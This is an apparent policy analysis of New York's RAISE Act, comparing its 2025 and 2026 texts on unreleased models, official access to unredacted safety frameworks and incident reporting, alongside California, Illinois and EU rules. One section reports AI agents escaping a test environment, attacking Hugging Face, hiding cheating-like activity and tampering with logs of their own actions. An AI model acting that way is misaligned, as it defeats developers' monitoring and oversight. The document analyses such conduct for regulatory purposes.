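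Neither StateScoop's article nor EconoTimes' mentions a lawsuit against the RAISE Act by the task force or a company. Opponents of state technology laws often sue shortly before the laws take effect, so a lawsuit could come in December or soon after. A challenger might ask a court to block the whole Act, or wait and contest a rule on complete frameworks if DIGIT adopts one.

If Congress overrides state AI laws, what New York's officials lose will depend on the federal law's exact wording. A ban on state rules for frontier models would probably end section 1429 and the duty to write frameworks. The attorney general's power to investigate fraud might survive, because it is much older and applies to every kind of business. If it did, the attorney general could still subpoena whatever a company had kept.

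## Whether the law reaches models that are never released

Officials can use a subpoena or a new DIGIT rule to get a document only if it exists. If a company never releases a model, the Act may not require the company to write much about it. How much the Act requires depends largely on the word "deploy", which the two texts define differently.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell could grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A law that applied only at release would miss the internal models for months, or permanently if the company never released them.

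### Two definitions of "deploy"

Under the 2025 text, which AGORA reproduces, a company deployed a model if it made the model foreseeably available to third parties or chose "to use" it, so a model could count as deployed even if no outsider had access to it. For example, if a company's staff used an unreleased model to draft contracts, the company needed a safety and security protocol before they started, and officials could ask to see the full version.

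The definition of "deploy" had exceptions for training or developing the model, for evaluating it or other frontier models, and for complying with federal or state law. A company could therefore test a model for months without deploying it under the law, which makes sense because developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

Because internal use counted as deployment, the ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm covered a company's internal use as well as its products. A company that withdrew a model from sale but let its staff keep using it was also still deploying it, so the five-year period for keeping the protocol had not started.

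Under the 2026 definition, codified in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The company's own use never counts, however heavy. Giving the model to outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it doesn't count either, so a company can send an unreleased model to an outside testing firm without deploying it.

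It's less clear how the Act treats a model that outsiders both test and benefit from. For example, a company might let 40 banks try an unreleased model for three months. The company mainly wants reports of faults, while the banks mainly want to find security holes in their own software. The Act doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The company's purpose seems the more natural choice because the company makes the model available, but that reading would let it call almost any early release a test.

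The Act also doesn't define "third party". A developer that gives a model to a sister company could argue that the model never left the corporate group. The regulator could reply that the drafters defined "affiliate" and used the term in the revenue test, so they could also have excluded affiliates from the definition of "deploy".

### Using one model to build another

One of the most valuable uses of an unreleased model is building the next one. Whether this counted as deployment under the 2025 text depends on a small difference in wording between two exceptions. The exception for evaluation covered "the frontier model or other frontier models", while the exception for training and development covered only "the frontier model".

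The drafters evidently knew how to include other models, but they added "or other frontier models" only to the exception for evaluation. If engineers used an older model to write the training code for a newer one, the company was therefore probably deploying the older model. "The frontier model" more naturally refers to the model in use than to whichever model the company was developing at the time. The company could have argued for the second reading, but then the drafters would have had no reason to add the extra words.

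Distillation is a fairly clear case because the company uses a large model to train a smaller one. It would have needed a protocol for the large model even if customers only got the small one.

An older model that scores a newer model's answers during reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The scoring evaluates another frontier model, which the 2025 text excepted, but the company uses the scores to train that model, and the text did not except training. A court might have considered the main purpose of the scores, which in this case is training.

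A company could also have kept training the same model and given each version a new name. If the versions were legally one model, using last month's version to improve this month's counted as "developing the frontier model" and fell within the exception. The 2025 text had no test for when an updated model became a new one.

Few companies could have relied on these exceptions for long. An engineer who used a model for AI research and later used it to fix the payroll software would then have been deploying it. Most large developers would also already have had to give the state a protocol because of their released models, so the dispute would have been about whether that protocol also had to cover the unreleased one.

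The 2026 text avoids this problem because its rules on internal use have no exceptions for training, development or evaluation. They therefore cover using one model to build another, even though that is never deployment. The new text is broader than the old one in this respect, although it gives officials less material to read.

### Which of the 2026 duties depend on release

Only the transparency report depends on deployment. A frontier developer has to publish one before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model that stays inside the company never gets a report, so the public never sees a summary of its risk assessments, their results or the role of outside evaluators. If the company uses a model internally for 18 months and then releases it, the report is due only at release.

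The other main duties (the framework, registration, internal-use summaries, incident reports and the ban on misleading statements) depend on what kind of company the developer is, or on whether something has gone wrong. A large developer's framework must cover its unreleased frontier models as well as its released ones.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so a large developer could need a framework before the model is useful.

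The duty to report incidents may start later, because it covers incidents involving a "frontier model", which the Act defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a company's first such model deceives its engineers after 6 × 10^25 operations of training, it isn't yet a frontier model on a literal reading, so the company doesn't have to report the deception. A regulator could argue that the definition covers a model still in training, but the past tense makes that harder.

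### What the framework must say about internal use

Three of the framework's ten headings deal with unreleased models. The broadest, paragraph (j) of section 1421(1) in the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, covers the risks of internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A useful response to paragraph (j) would explain what software monitors the model, who reads the alerts and what happens if the model switches the software off.

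Paragraph (d) is the closest the Act comes to a release check for unreleased models. It covers how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The Act doesn't define "extensively", so each company can set its own threshold. If a company set the threshold at more than 1,000 employees using the model, it would exclude a team of 40 researchers running 100,000 copies, which could easily be the riskier use. A threshold based on computing power or on what the model is allowed to do without supervision would work better, and DIGIT could try to set one by rule.

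Paragraph (g) covers the security of unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", so it applies to an employee who copies the weights as well as to a foreign hacker.

The weakness of all three headings is that the company chooses what to write. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this criticism of California's law, under which a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The advocacy group considered the bill that became New York's 2025 text the better model because it required reasonable protections.

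New York's requirement for descriptions "in detail" should rule out a one-sentence answer, but a detailed description of a weak process would probably still comply. A company could also drop a promise about internal use by changing its framework, and might not have to tell the public for nearly a month.

Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards for risk assessments, companies have a reason to do them less rigorously. This matters more for an unreleased model because outsiders can't run their own tests on it and compare the results.

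### Companies with little or no revenue

Most AI companies earn revenue by releasing products, so a revenue threshold is a poor way to cover a company that never releases its models. Because money from investors isn't revenue, a company could raise $3 billion, spend $1 billion of it on training, use the resulting model only for its own research, and still be well below the $500 million threshold.

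Under the 2026 text, that company would have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, and the attorney general could not seek the Act's penalties if the company ignored those duties. It would not have to produce a transparency report unless it released a model, and even then the report would not have to cover risk.

The test counts the revenue of the developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, companies the developer controls, and companies that share a parent with it. An outside investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the developer, and a 10 percent stake normally wouldn't give it control.

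The test also lags because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company that launches its first product in February 2027 and earns $2 billion by December doesn't become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028.

The lighter treatment of smaller companies came from California, where the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among the amendments to SB 53, along with the decision to require frameworks only from large developers. Such rules are usually meant to spare small firms paperwork they can't afford. That is reasonable for a company with 20 employees and a modest budget, but a company that can pay for a billion-dollar training run can afford to write a safety plan.

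The 2025 text instead based coverage on computing spending and would have covered this company. New York may still change its approach, since a proposed follow-up bill would give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Models outside New York

Both texts apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this as a qualifier that New York added to California's scope.

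The limit matters mainly for internal models, because the company decides who can use them and where. A popular released model will have users in New York, so the limit hardly affects it. The limit also applies to each model separately, so a company with a large Manhattan office could register with DIGIT because of its public models and still keep its most capable model outside the Act by giving access only to staff in California.

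It isn't clear how much activity in New York is enough for the law to apply. A company whose engineer writes some of the training code in Buffalo is probably developing the model partly in the state. The case is harder if a lawyer in Manhattan asks the model to summarise a contract and the computers running it are in Texas. The company could argue that the model operates where the computers are, and the regulator could answer that it operates where people use it. The words "in part" favour the regulator's broader view.

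A company probably wouldn't reorganise its research just to avoid New York's law, because it would lose the help of its New York staff and might still have to comply with California's law. It may find it easier to write a single framework for all its models, which would tell the public something about how it handles the excluded model. But New York could not penalise it for breaking the framework's rules on that model, and DIGIT would have no right to a summary of the risks.

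### Four hypothetical models

The table compares four models, each trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $150 million. The companies behind the first three have $3 billion a year in revenue. The company behind the fourth has an office in New York and plenty of investors' money but no revenue, and it uses its model only internally. Wherever a model is used internally, staff write ordinary software with it, so none of the exceptions in the 2025 text applies.

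| Model | Duties under the 2025 text | Officials' access under the 2025 text | Duties under the 2026 text | What officials get under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released to the public | Protocol, test records, safeguards, incident reports | Full protocol on request | Framework, transparency report, registration, incident reports, and summaries of any assessments of internal use | Published documents with redactions, and the confidential reports |
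| Internal only, with staff in New York using it | The same | Full protocol on request | The same, but without a transparency report | Published framework with redactions, and the confidential reports |
| Internal only, wholly outside New York | None for this model | None for this model | None for this model | Nothing about this model, unless the company volunteers it |
| Internal only, company without revenue | Protocol, test records, safeguards, incident reports | Full protocol on request | Incident reports and the ban on misleading statements | An incident report, if there is an incident |

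The change is greatest for a company without revenue. The 2025 text would have let the attorney general read its whole safety plan at any time. The company doesn't need a plan under the 2026 text, and the state may not know that the model exists.

The comparison is closer for the internal model with New York staff, because officials lose the full protocol but gain regular summaries of the company's risk assessments. An official who wanted early warning of a new risk might prefer the summaries, while one who suspected the company of cutting corners would want the protocol.

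Neither text gives officials direct access to information about the model outside New York. Under the 2025 text, though, they might have learned about it by accident if the company had one protocol for all its models. An official who asked for the full copy because of a released model would probably have read the rules for the unreleased one too.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face. New York's reporting duty didn't apply because the 2026 text was not yet in force. But Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, which makes the event a good test of the definition.

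| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face incident qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but there was no known injury |
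| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The injury requirement excludes two of the four kinds of incident, even though the agents arguably did escape OpenAI's control. The committee's list of amendments to SB 53 shows that California narrowed some kinds to incidents that "actually result in harm", and New York copied the narrower wording.

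The definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and the incident meets only the first. The conduct must be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or an escape from the developer's control, and this incident fits both descriptions. There must also be a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The incident caused nothing close to that much harm, so it is hard to argue that such a risk materialised.

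The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought they might have, but the public facts at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came on 26 August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their analysis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports their finding that the agents tried to conceal activity that might look like cheating and ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

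This makes deception much easier to establish, but the deception must also have been aimed at OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". According to METR and Redwood, the agents' main target was the automated system that scored their test. OpenAI could argue a scoring system only gives marks and isn't a form of control. But the company relied on it to find out what its models had done, and a falsified log could mislead a human investigator as easily as a scoring program. The element is probably met, though a court might want to know exactly which logs the agents changed and who used them.

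Sources also disagree about the exception for tests. California's law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider it arguable that the exception doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is better. KQED's would exempt deception during any safety test, which is when a company is most likely to notice it.

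The hardest element to establish is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident meets it, because the financial harm was limited, nobody was injured, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. OpenAI could add that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products get.

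There is a reasonable case on the other side. The Act requires the event to occur in a manner that "demonstrates" increased risk, which could mean showing that the danger is greater than people had thought. Forlini reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach for about a week. If hundreds of agents can attack another company without their developer noticing, a similar attack on a hospital or a bank looks more plausible than before. A cautious company would report such an incident, but one that preferred not to would have a respectable legal argument.

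California has taken the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings on concealment. His view doesn't bind New York, so DIGIT could decide that a similar incident in 2027 has to be reported.

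For DIGIT to receive a report, the unreleased model would also need a link to New York. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, so the state could argue that a model breaking into the company's systems was operating partly in New York, though that argument would be weaker if the servers were elsewhere. A simpler link would be OpenAI staff in New York who had helped build the model or used it.

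New York's 72-hour deadline would not have forced OpenAI to report sooner than it did. According to Forlini's timeline, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. If the 72 hours had started with that discovery, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI voluntarily told the public. The law would make more difference with a company that had decided to say nothing.

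The 2025 text would probably have covered the incident. It defined "safety incidents" to include a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The definition required no injury or deception, and the increase in risk didn't have to be material. The duty didn't depend on deployment, so it also covered unreleased models.

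The access clause would have worked less directly. Running a model to evaluate it did not count as deployment, so the test alone would not have required OpenAI to have a protocol for the unreleased model. But OpenAI would have needed a protocol for the other models it had on the market. The attorney general could have requested the full copy of that protocol the day the news broke and checked it for rules on keeping models contained during tests.

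Under the 2026 text, even a company that accepted its duty to report could send DIGIT little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how strong the barriers around the models were, how the company detected the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. The incident form doesn't have to include questions about any of these points. The Act doesn't exclude evaluations from internal use, so the company's next internal-use summary might cover some of them, but only if the company had assessed the risk and chose to include the details.

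## The case for and against state access, and what other laws do

The debate is over who outside an AI company should read the redacted parts of its safety plan, and whether a state official is the right person to do so. Hardly anyone proposes that companies publish these plans in full.

### What an official could do with a full copy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that proposes independent audits of AI companies, makes the general case for giving someone outside the company access to confidential material. Publication alone can't establish whether a company's safeguards exist, because many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. In other industries, auditors read the private material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The paper proposes access for auditors rather than officials, so its argument supports outside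 access but doesn't establish who should have it.

Ben Snyder, who directs state policy at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, supports state involvement. He told StateScoop that much of what regulators know about AI risks comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who raise concerns, sometimes damaging their careers. A right to see documents would give officials a source of information that doesn't depend on either.

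Officials could most easily check the redactions themselves. In the earlier example, the company blacks out its 20 percent limit on the biological-weapons exercise. An official with the full copy could see in a few minutes whether the redaction covers a number, a dangerous procedure or an admission that nobody has set a limit yet. The right of access would probably also change what companies black out, even if the state made few requests, because a company's lawyers would have to be ready to defend hiding any passage the attorney general might read.

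An official could also check whether a company does what it promised. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Outsiders can't enforce a commitment that has been redacted. Suppose a framework requires two teams to approve every release, and the company redacts that requirement. If it then released a model with one approval, it would break New York's law, and nobody outside the company would know. An official with the full copy would know to ask for the second approval, but would need other records to prove that it was missing.

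The third argument is that officials could act before anyone gets hurt. They might find a lax limit in a full plan months before anything went wrong, including during the internal use that worries Narayan.

This argument was stronger under the 2025 text, which would have banned deploying unreasonably risky models. An attorney general who read a reckless limit could then have sued over it. Without that ban, an official who thought 20 percent was far too high could complain to the company but couldn't make it choose a lower figure. Restoring the access clause alone would therefore achieve less than it seems to.

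### Trade secrets and leaks

Nobody seriously disputes that safety plans contain trade secrets, or that companies may keep them out of the public copy. Opponents of state access must also show that officials can't be trusted with those secrets. This is harder to show, because regulators in other fields read valuable secrets all the time. For example, a drug company seeking U.S. approval has to tell the Food and Drug Administration exactly how it makes the drug.

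The objection is stronger for AI in one respect, because the few people who can judge these documents change employers often. *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's report on California's frontier AI law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists its contributors' new jobs in its notes. One writer has since joined the California office that receives AI incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them has misused information. But a state that hires capable reviewers should expect some of them to later work for competitors of the companies they reviewed, and it would need rules about what they may take with them.

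Security details are a bigger worry than commercial ones, because a leak could help someone steal a model. In June 2022, California's Department of Justice, which the state's attorney general runs, accidentally exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry permits when it launched an online dashboard of firearms statistics. A state office could make a similar mistake with a description of how a company guards its model weights.

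Narayan's proposal for a secure channel between states would partly solve this, because New York wouldn't have to build a secure storage system from scratch. However, the channel protects a document in transit and on the platform, and does much less once an official has downloaded it. Narayan also had incident reports and short summaries in mind, which are less dangerous than a full plan.

A narrower right would remove much of the risk. Officials could take copies of the sections on thresholds, testing and internal approval, but read the cybersecurity section only on the company's premises or on a system that prevents copying. The legislature could also write a confidentiality rule for AI frameworks similar to the one in New York's Banking Law, which makes the state's bank examination reports confidential and generally protects them from subpoenas. Such a rule would be a sensible condition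 of any new access right.

Even with confidentiality rules, state access may change what companies write. An engineer who expects the attorney general to read a safety plan may leave out a frank account of what the tests can't detect. The 2026 text already gives companies a reason to keep frameworks vague, and a right of access would add another unless the law also set a minimum level of detail.

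### Whether officials would understand what they read

New York's reviewers are new to this work. DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, Spangler reported. Snyder himself accepts that expertise matters, and wants reviewers with the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that they can question claims "without companies being able to run circles around them".

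How much this counts against access depends on what an official is trying to find out. A lawyer can tell whether a redacted paragraph contains the number the company says it contains, or whether the company changed a limit the week before a release. Judging whether a 20 percent limit is strict takes someone who knows biology and has seen how other companies run similar exercises. Access would help officials make that comparison. An office that read every large developer's full framework would soon know what was normal and what was unusual, which no outsider can learn from redacted copies.

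Giving documents to an office that can't judge them could also make a weak plan look safer. If DIGIT received a company's complete framework and raised no objection, the company could tell customers and investors that the state had seen it.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects to the Act on constitutional grounds, arguing that it strengthens state officials at the expense of legislative oversight. The old access clause is open to this criticism, since it let the attorney general demand a document without giving a reason. But it was narrow, because the legislature had decided which document officials could see and what companies could remove. The 2026 text lets DIGIT decide whether companies must send their frameworks at all. Anyone worried about executive discretion should probably prefer the old clause to the new rulemaking power.

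### When several states ask

Companies would rather deal with one regulator than fifty. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, counted more than a thousand pending AI bills nationwide, including over 130 in New York. He argued that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation", and that states can't serve as laboratories when one or two large ones effectively set the rules for everyone.

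This complaint has some force against state AI laws in general, but it is weaker against access to a document that a company already has. Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical, so a company can write one and use it in both states. If ten states asked for the full version, the company would have to send the same file ten times. The expensive part is writing and following the framework, which companies must do whether or not anyone asks to see it.

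Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) argue in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that the convergence of the New York and California laws matters more than their differences, which they call minor but meaningful. A right of access to unredacted protocols would add another difference, but it wouldn't force a company to test its models in two ways or keep two sets of thresholds.

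Duplication makes the leak problem worse. If, for illustration, each state office had a 1 percent chance of leaking a plan in a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one leak among ten offices would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. This added risk is a better argument against ten separate rights of access than the paperwork is. One solution would be for one state to hold the document and for reviewers from the others to read it there.

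A federal law could end the duplication by overriding the state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal draft could displace several state laws, including all three that cover frontier developers.

### What outsiders have learned from the inside

A count of what companies redact would be the most direct evidence on whether officials need the full documents. California's law has the same redaction rules as New York's and has applied since 1 January 2026, so companies have had most of a year to publish redacted frameworks. The summary of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) gives no figure for redactions.

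A low count would be hard to interpret anyway. A framework may have no redactions because the company is open, or because it wrote in terms too general to need any. It would be more useful to know how many frameworks give an actual number for each dangerous capability, how many redact the number and how many never mention one. Access to full copies would help with the second group but not the third.

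Outside evaluators offer better evidence because some of them have read material that the public can't. In August 2025, the research organisation METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 model. OpenAI had let METR read the model's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers, and had supplied background information about how it trained the model. This access helped METR judge whether it could trust its own test results. In return, METR had to get approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing the report.

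Two months later, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage work inside the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of Anthropic's argument. If Anthropic had sent DIGIT only a two-sentence summary of the report, as New York's law would allow, DIGIT would have seen the conclusion but not the reasoning that METR questioned.

The arrangements became more formal in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other groups, each working within an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information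 and ask them to delay.

The Hugging Face investigation is the best example of why internal company material matters. According to StateScoop, Snyder complained that the outside researchers had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. They still found the evidence of concealment that arguably makes the incident reportable.

These cases make it hard for a large developer to argue that no outsider can safely read its confidential material. They are weaker evidence that a state right of access would work as well. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms, and METR can't fine either of them. An engineer who speaks freely to METR might reasonably say very little to a lawyer from the attorney general's office. Anthropic likened its METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiner or decide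 what the examiner publishes.

Embedded evaluators can also ask follow-up questions and look at how staff apply a rule, while the access clause would have given officials only the full protocol. But the clause would have applied to every large developer, including any that would never invite METR in, and those are probably the companies whose redactions most need checking.

### California's two attempts

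New York's access clause closely resembles one in SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have required a developer to publish a redacted safety and security protocol, keep the unredacted copy and give the attorney general access to that copy on request. It would also have required annual outside audits starting in 2026 and let the attorney general request the full audit reports.

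SB 1047 was better drafted than New York's clause in one important way, because it exempted protocols from California's public-records law once the attorney general had obtained them. The 2025 New York text closely resembles SB 1047 in many places, including the requirement to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but it has no such exemption. New York could therefore have avoided this gap, and opponents can't treat it as a flaw in state access itself.

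The bill also covered unreleased models. A developer needed its protocol before it began training a covered model, and had to assess the model before using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Under New York's 2025 text, the developer could wait until it deployed the model.

Newsom's veto message criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, not for letting the attorney general read protocols. He then convened a group of experts. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to carry out those recommendations, and as much narrower than SB 1047.

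California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies heavily on developers' word and gives officials few means of verifying it. Large developers write their own frameworks and publish them with redactions, and no clause lets an official ask for the full version. As in New York, the company keeps the redacted information for five years. California's attorney general could probably obtain it with an investigative subpoena, but would need an investigation first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, which seems generous given that officials have no right to the unredacted document. They do accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

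SB 53 covers unreleased models in much the same way as New York's 2026 text. Frameworks must cover internal use, and large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. A company can set a different reasonable schedule in California by notifying the office in writing, but in New York DIGIT has to agree.

Morrison Foerster notes that California's law protects whistleblowers and that the RAISE Act does not. An employee who has read the full framework can sometimes tell officials what a redaction hides, at least when something looks wrong enough to report. But officials can't rely on whistleblowers for routine checks.

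The access right disappeared as states moved towards milder laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after SB 1047, state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. New York's bill was part of that shift and still had its access clause in mid-2025, so a focus on transparency is compatible with an access right. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that by June 2026 the strictest state proposals had failed to gain support, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Companies already published safety frameworks but did not generally give the full versions to state attorneys general.

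### Illinois

Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law, SB 315. AEI describes it, like the California and New York laws, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California's law inspired it. SB 315's definition of a critical safety incident matches New York's and isn't limited to released models.

The resemblance makes a right to unredacted frameworks unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because such a right can fit in a single sub-clause, as New York's did. Whether Illinois's SB 315 includes one depends on the wording of its clauses about redaction and about what companies must send the state.

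### The European Union

European officials have a much stronger right to see documents. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including their testing process and results. They must provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can also demand further information it needs to check compliance. If documents aren't enough, it can require access to a model and conduct its own evaluation.

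The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, 600 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

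A code of practice published in July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks, and to each update, within five business days of confirming them. They also promise a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. Officials don't have to ask for either. The public gets a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive material.

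Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to comply with the Act, so the Commission can still request its documentation. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines on the Act bind companies or courts, though together they are the most authoritative reading of the Act available until a court rules.

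OpenAI is a signatory, so from January the European Commission should have a full copy of its European safety framework, while New York may have only a redacted web page about many of the same models. The two frameworks may differ, but a signatory that says it can't safely give New York a full plan would have to explain why it can give one to the Commission. Its best answer would be that the EU has strict confidentiality rules and New York has none for frameworks.

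New York's new law covers models that stay inside a company more broadly than EU law does, although New York officials will see less than their EU counterparts. Most of the EU AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the European market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. A model used only for a company's internal processes generally falls outside the Act, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Signatories to the EU code commit to assessing models during development, but this mainly helps with models that are on their way to market.

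The table leaves out Illinois.

| Law | Do officials get the unredacted plan? | Are unreleased models covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 text | On request, except where federal law requires redactions | Yes, once the company uses them for more than training, evaluation or legal compliance |
| New York, 2026 text | No express right | Yes, through frameworks, incident reports and internal-use summaries |
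| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney general, on request | Yes, from before training |
| California, SB 53 | No express right | Yes, much as in New York's 2026 text |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, on request | Mostly not |
| EU code of practice | Automatically, from companies that sign | Partly, during development for the market |

### Two bills that would change New York's law

Senator Gounardes has introduced two bills that build on the 2026 text. The first, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), dates from 15 May. It would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would have to consult academics, companies, civil society and the attorney general, among others, and review the standards every year.

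S10456 would not give DIGIT the power to see documents. It would make access more useful than it is under the 2026 text, because DIGIT could decide that a 20 percent limit was too high and require a lower one. It might also make access more necessary. If the standard were 10 percent and a company redacted its figure, DIGIT couldn't tell from the published framework whether the company complied. DIGIT would need a separate rule under section 1429 to get the full copy, or would have to require companies to publish the figure.

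An advantage of the July 2028 deadline is that DIGIT would by then have seen eighteen months of frameworks under New York's law and could base its standards on what companies actually write. But it would be working from redacted copies unless it had already made a rule on access.

The second bill, S10731, is far more ambitious. Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October 2026 under the name RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop, it would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models. This threshold would bring in well-funded companies with no revenue, but the start-up in the first section's example, which spent $150 million on a model, would fall far below it.

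Under the bill, covered companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* adds that they would also report on their computing resources, and that the bill would require a risk assessment every 90 days. That requirement would fill a gap, because the current law sets no minimum frequency for assessments of internal use. Companies would also have 72 hours to tell the state about a significant increase in risk or in the automation of their research.

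The part closest to the old access clause is a system of state-licensed independent examiners who would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Snyder considers this one of the bill's most important provisions. Examiners could hardly do the job from a redacted web page, so they would need to read internal documents. The system would also answer several objections to access, because the examiners would have the expertise DIGIT lacks and the most sensitive material might never need to leave the company.

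Officials might not see that material themselves, since BKReader's account of the bill mentions no right for DIGIT or the attorney general to demand a company's documents. If examiners sent the state only their conclusions, officials would know more than they do now about whether a company's safeguards work, but they still couldn't check a particular redaction. They would also be relying on the examiners' independence, which would depend largely on who paid the examiners and who assigned them to companies.

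The bill would give officials more ways to act on what they learned. DIGIT could limit the computing power a company uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A first violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under the 2026 text.

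S10456 is in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, and S10731 was in the Rules Committee in early November. Both bills will expire when the legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December 2026, the day before the 2026 text takes effect, unless the legislature passes them in a special session before then. If they expire, Gounardes will have to reintroduce them under new numbers.
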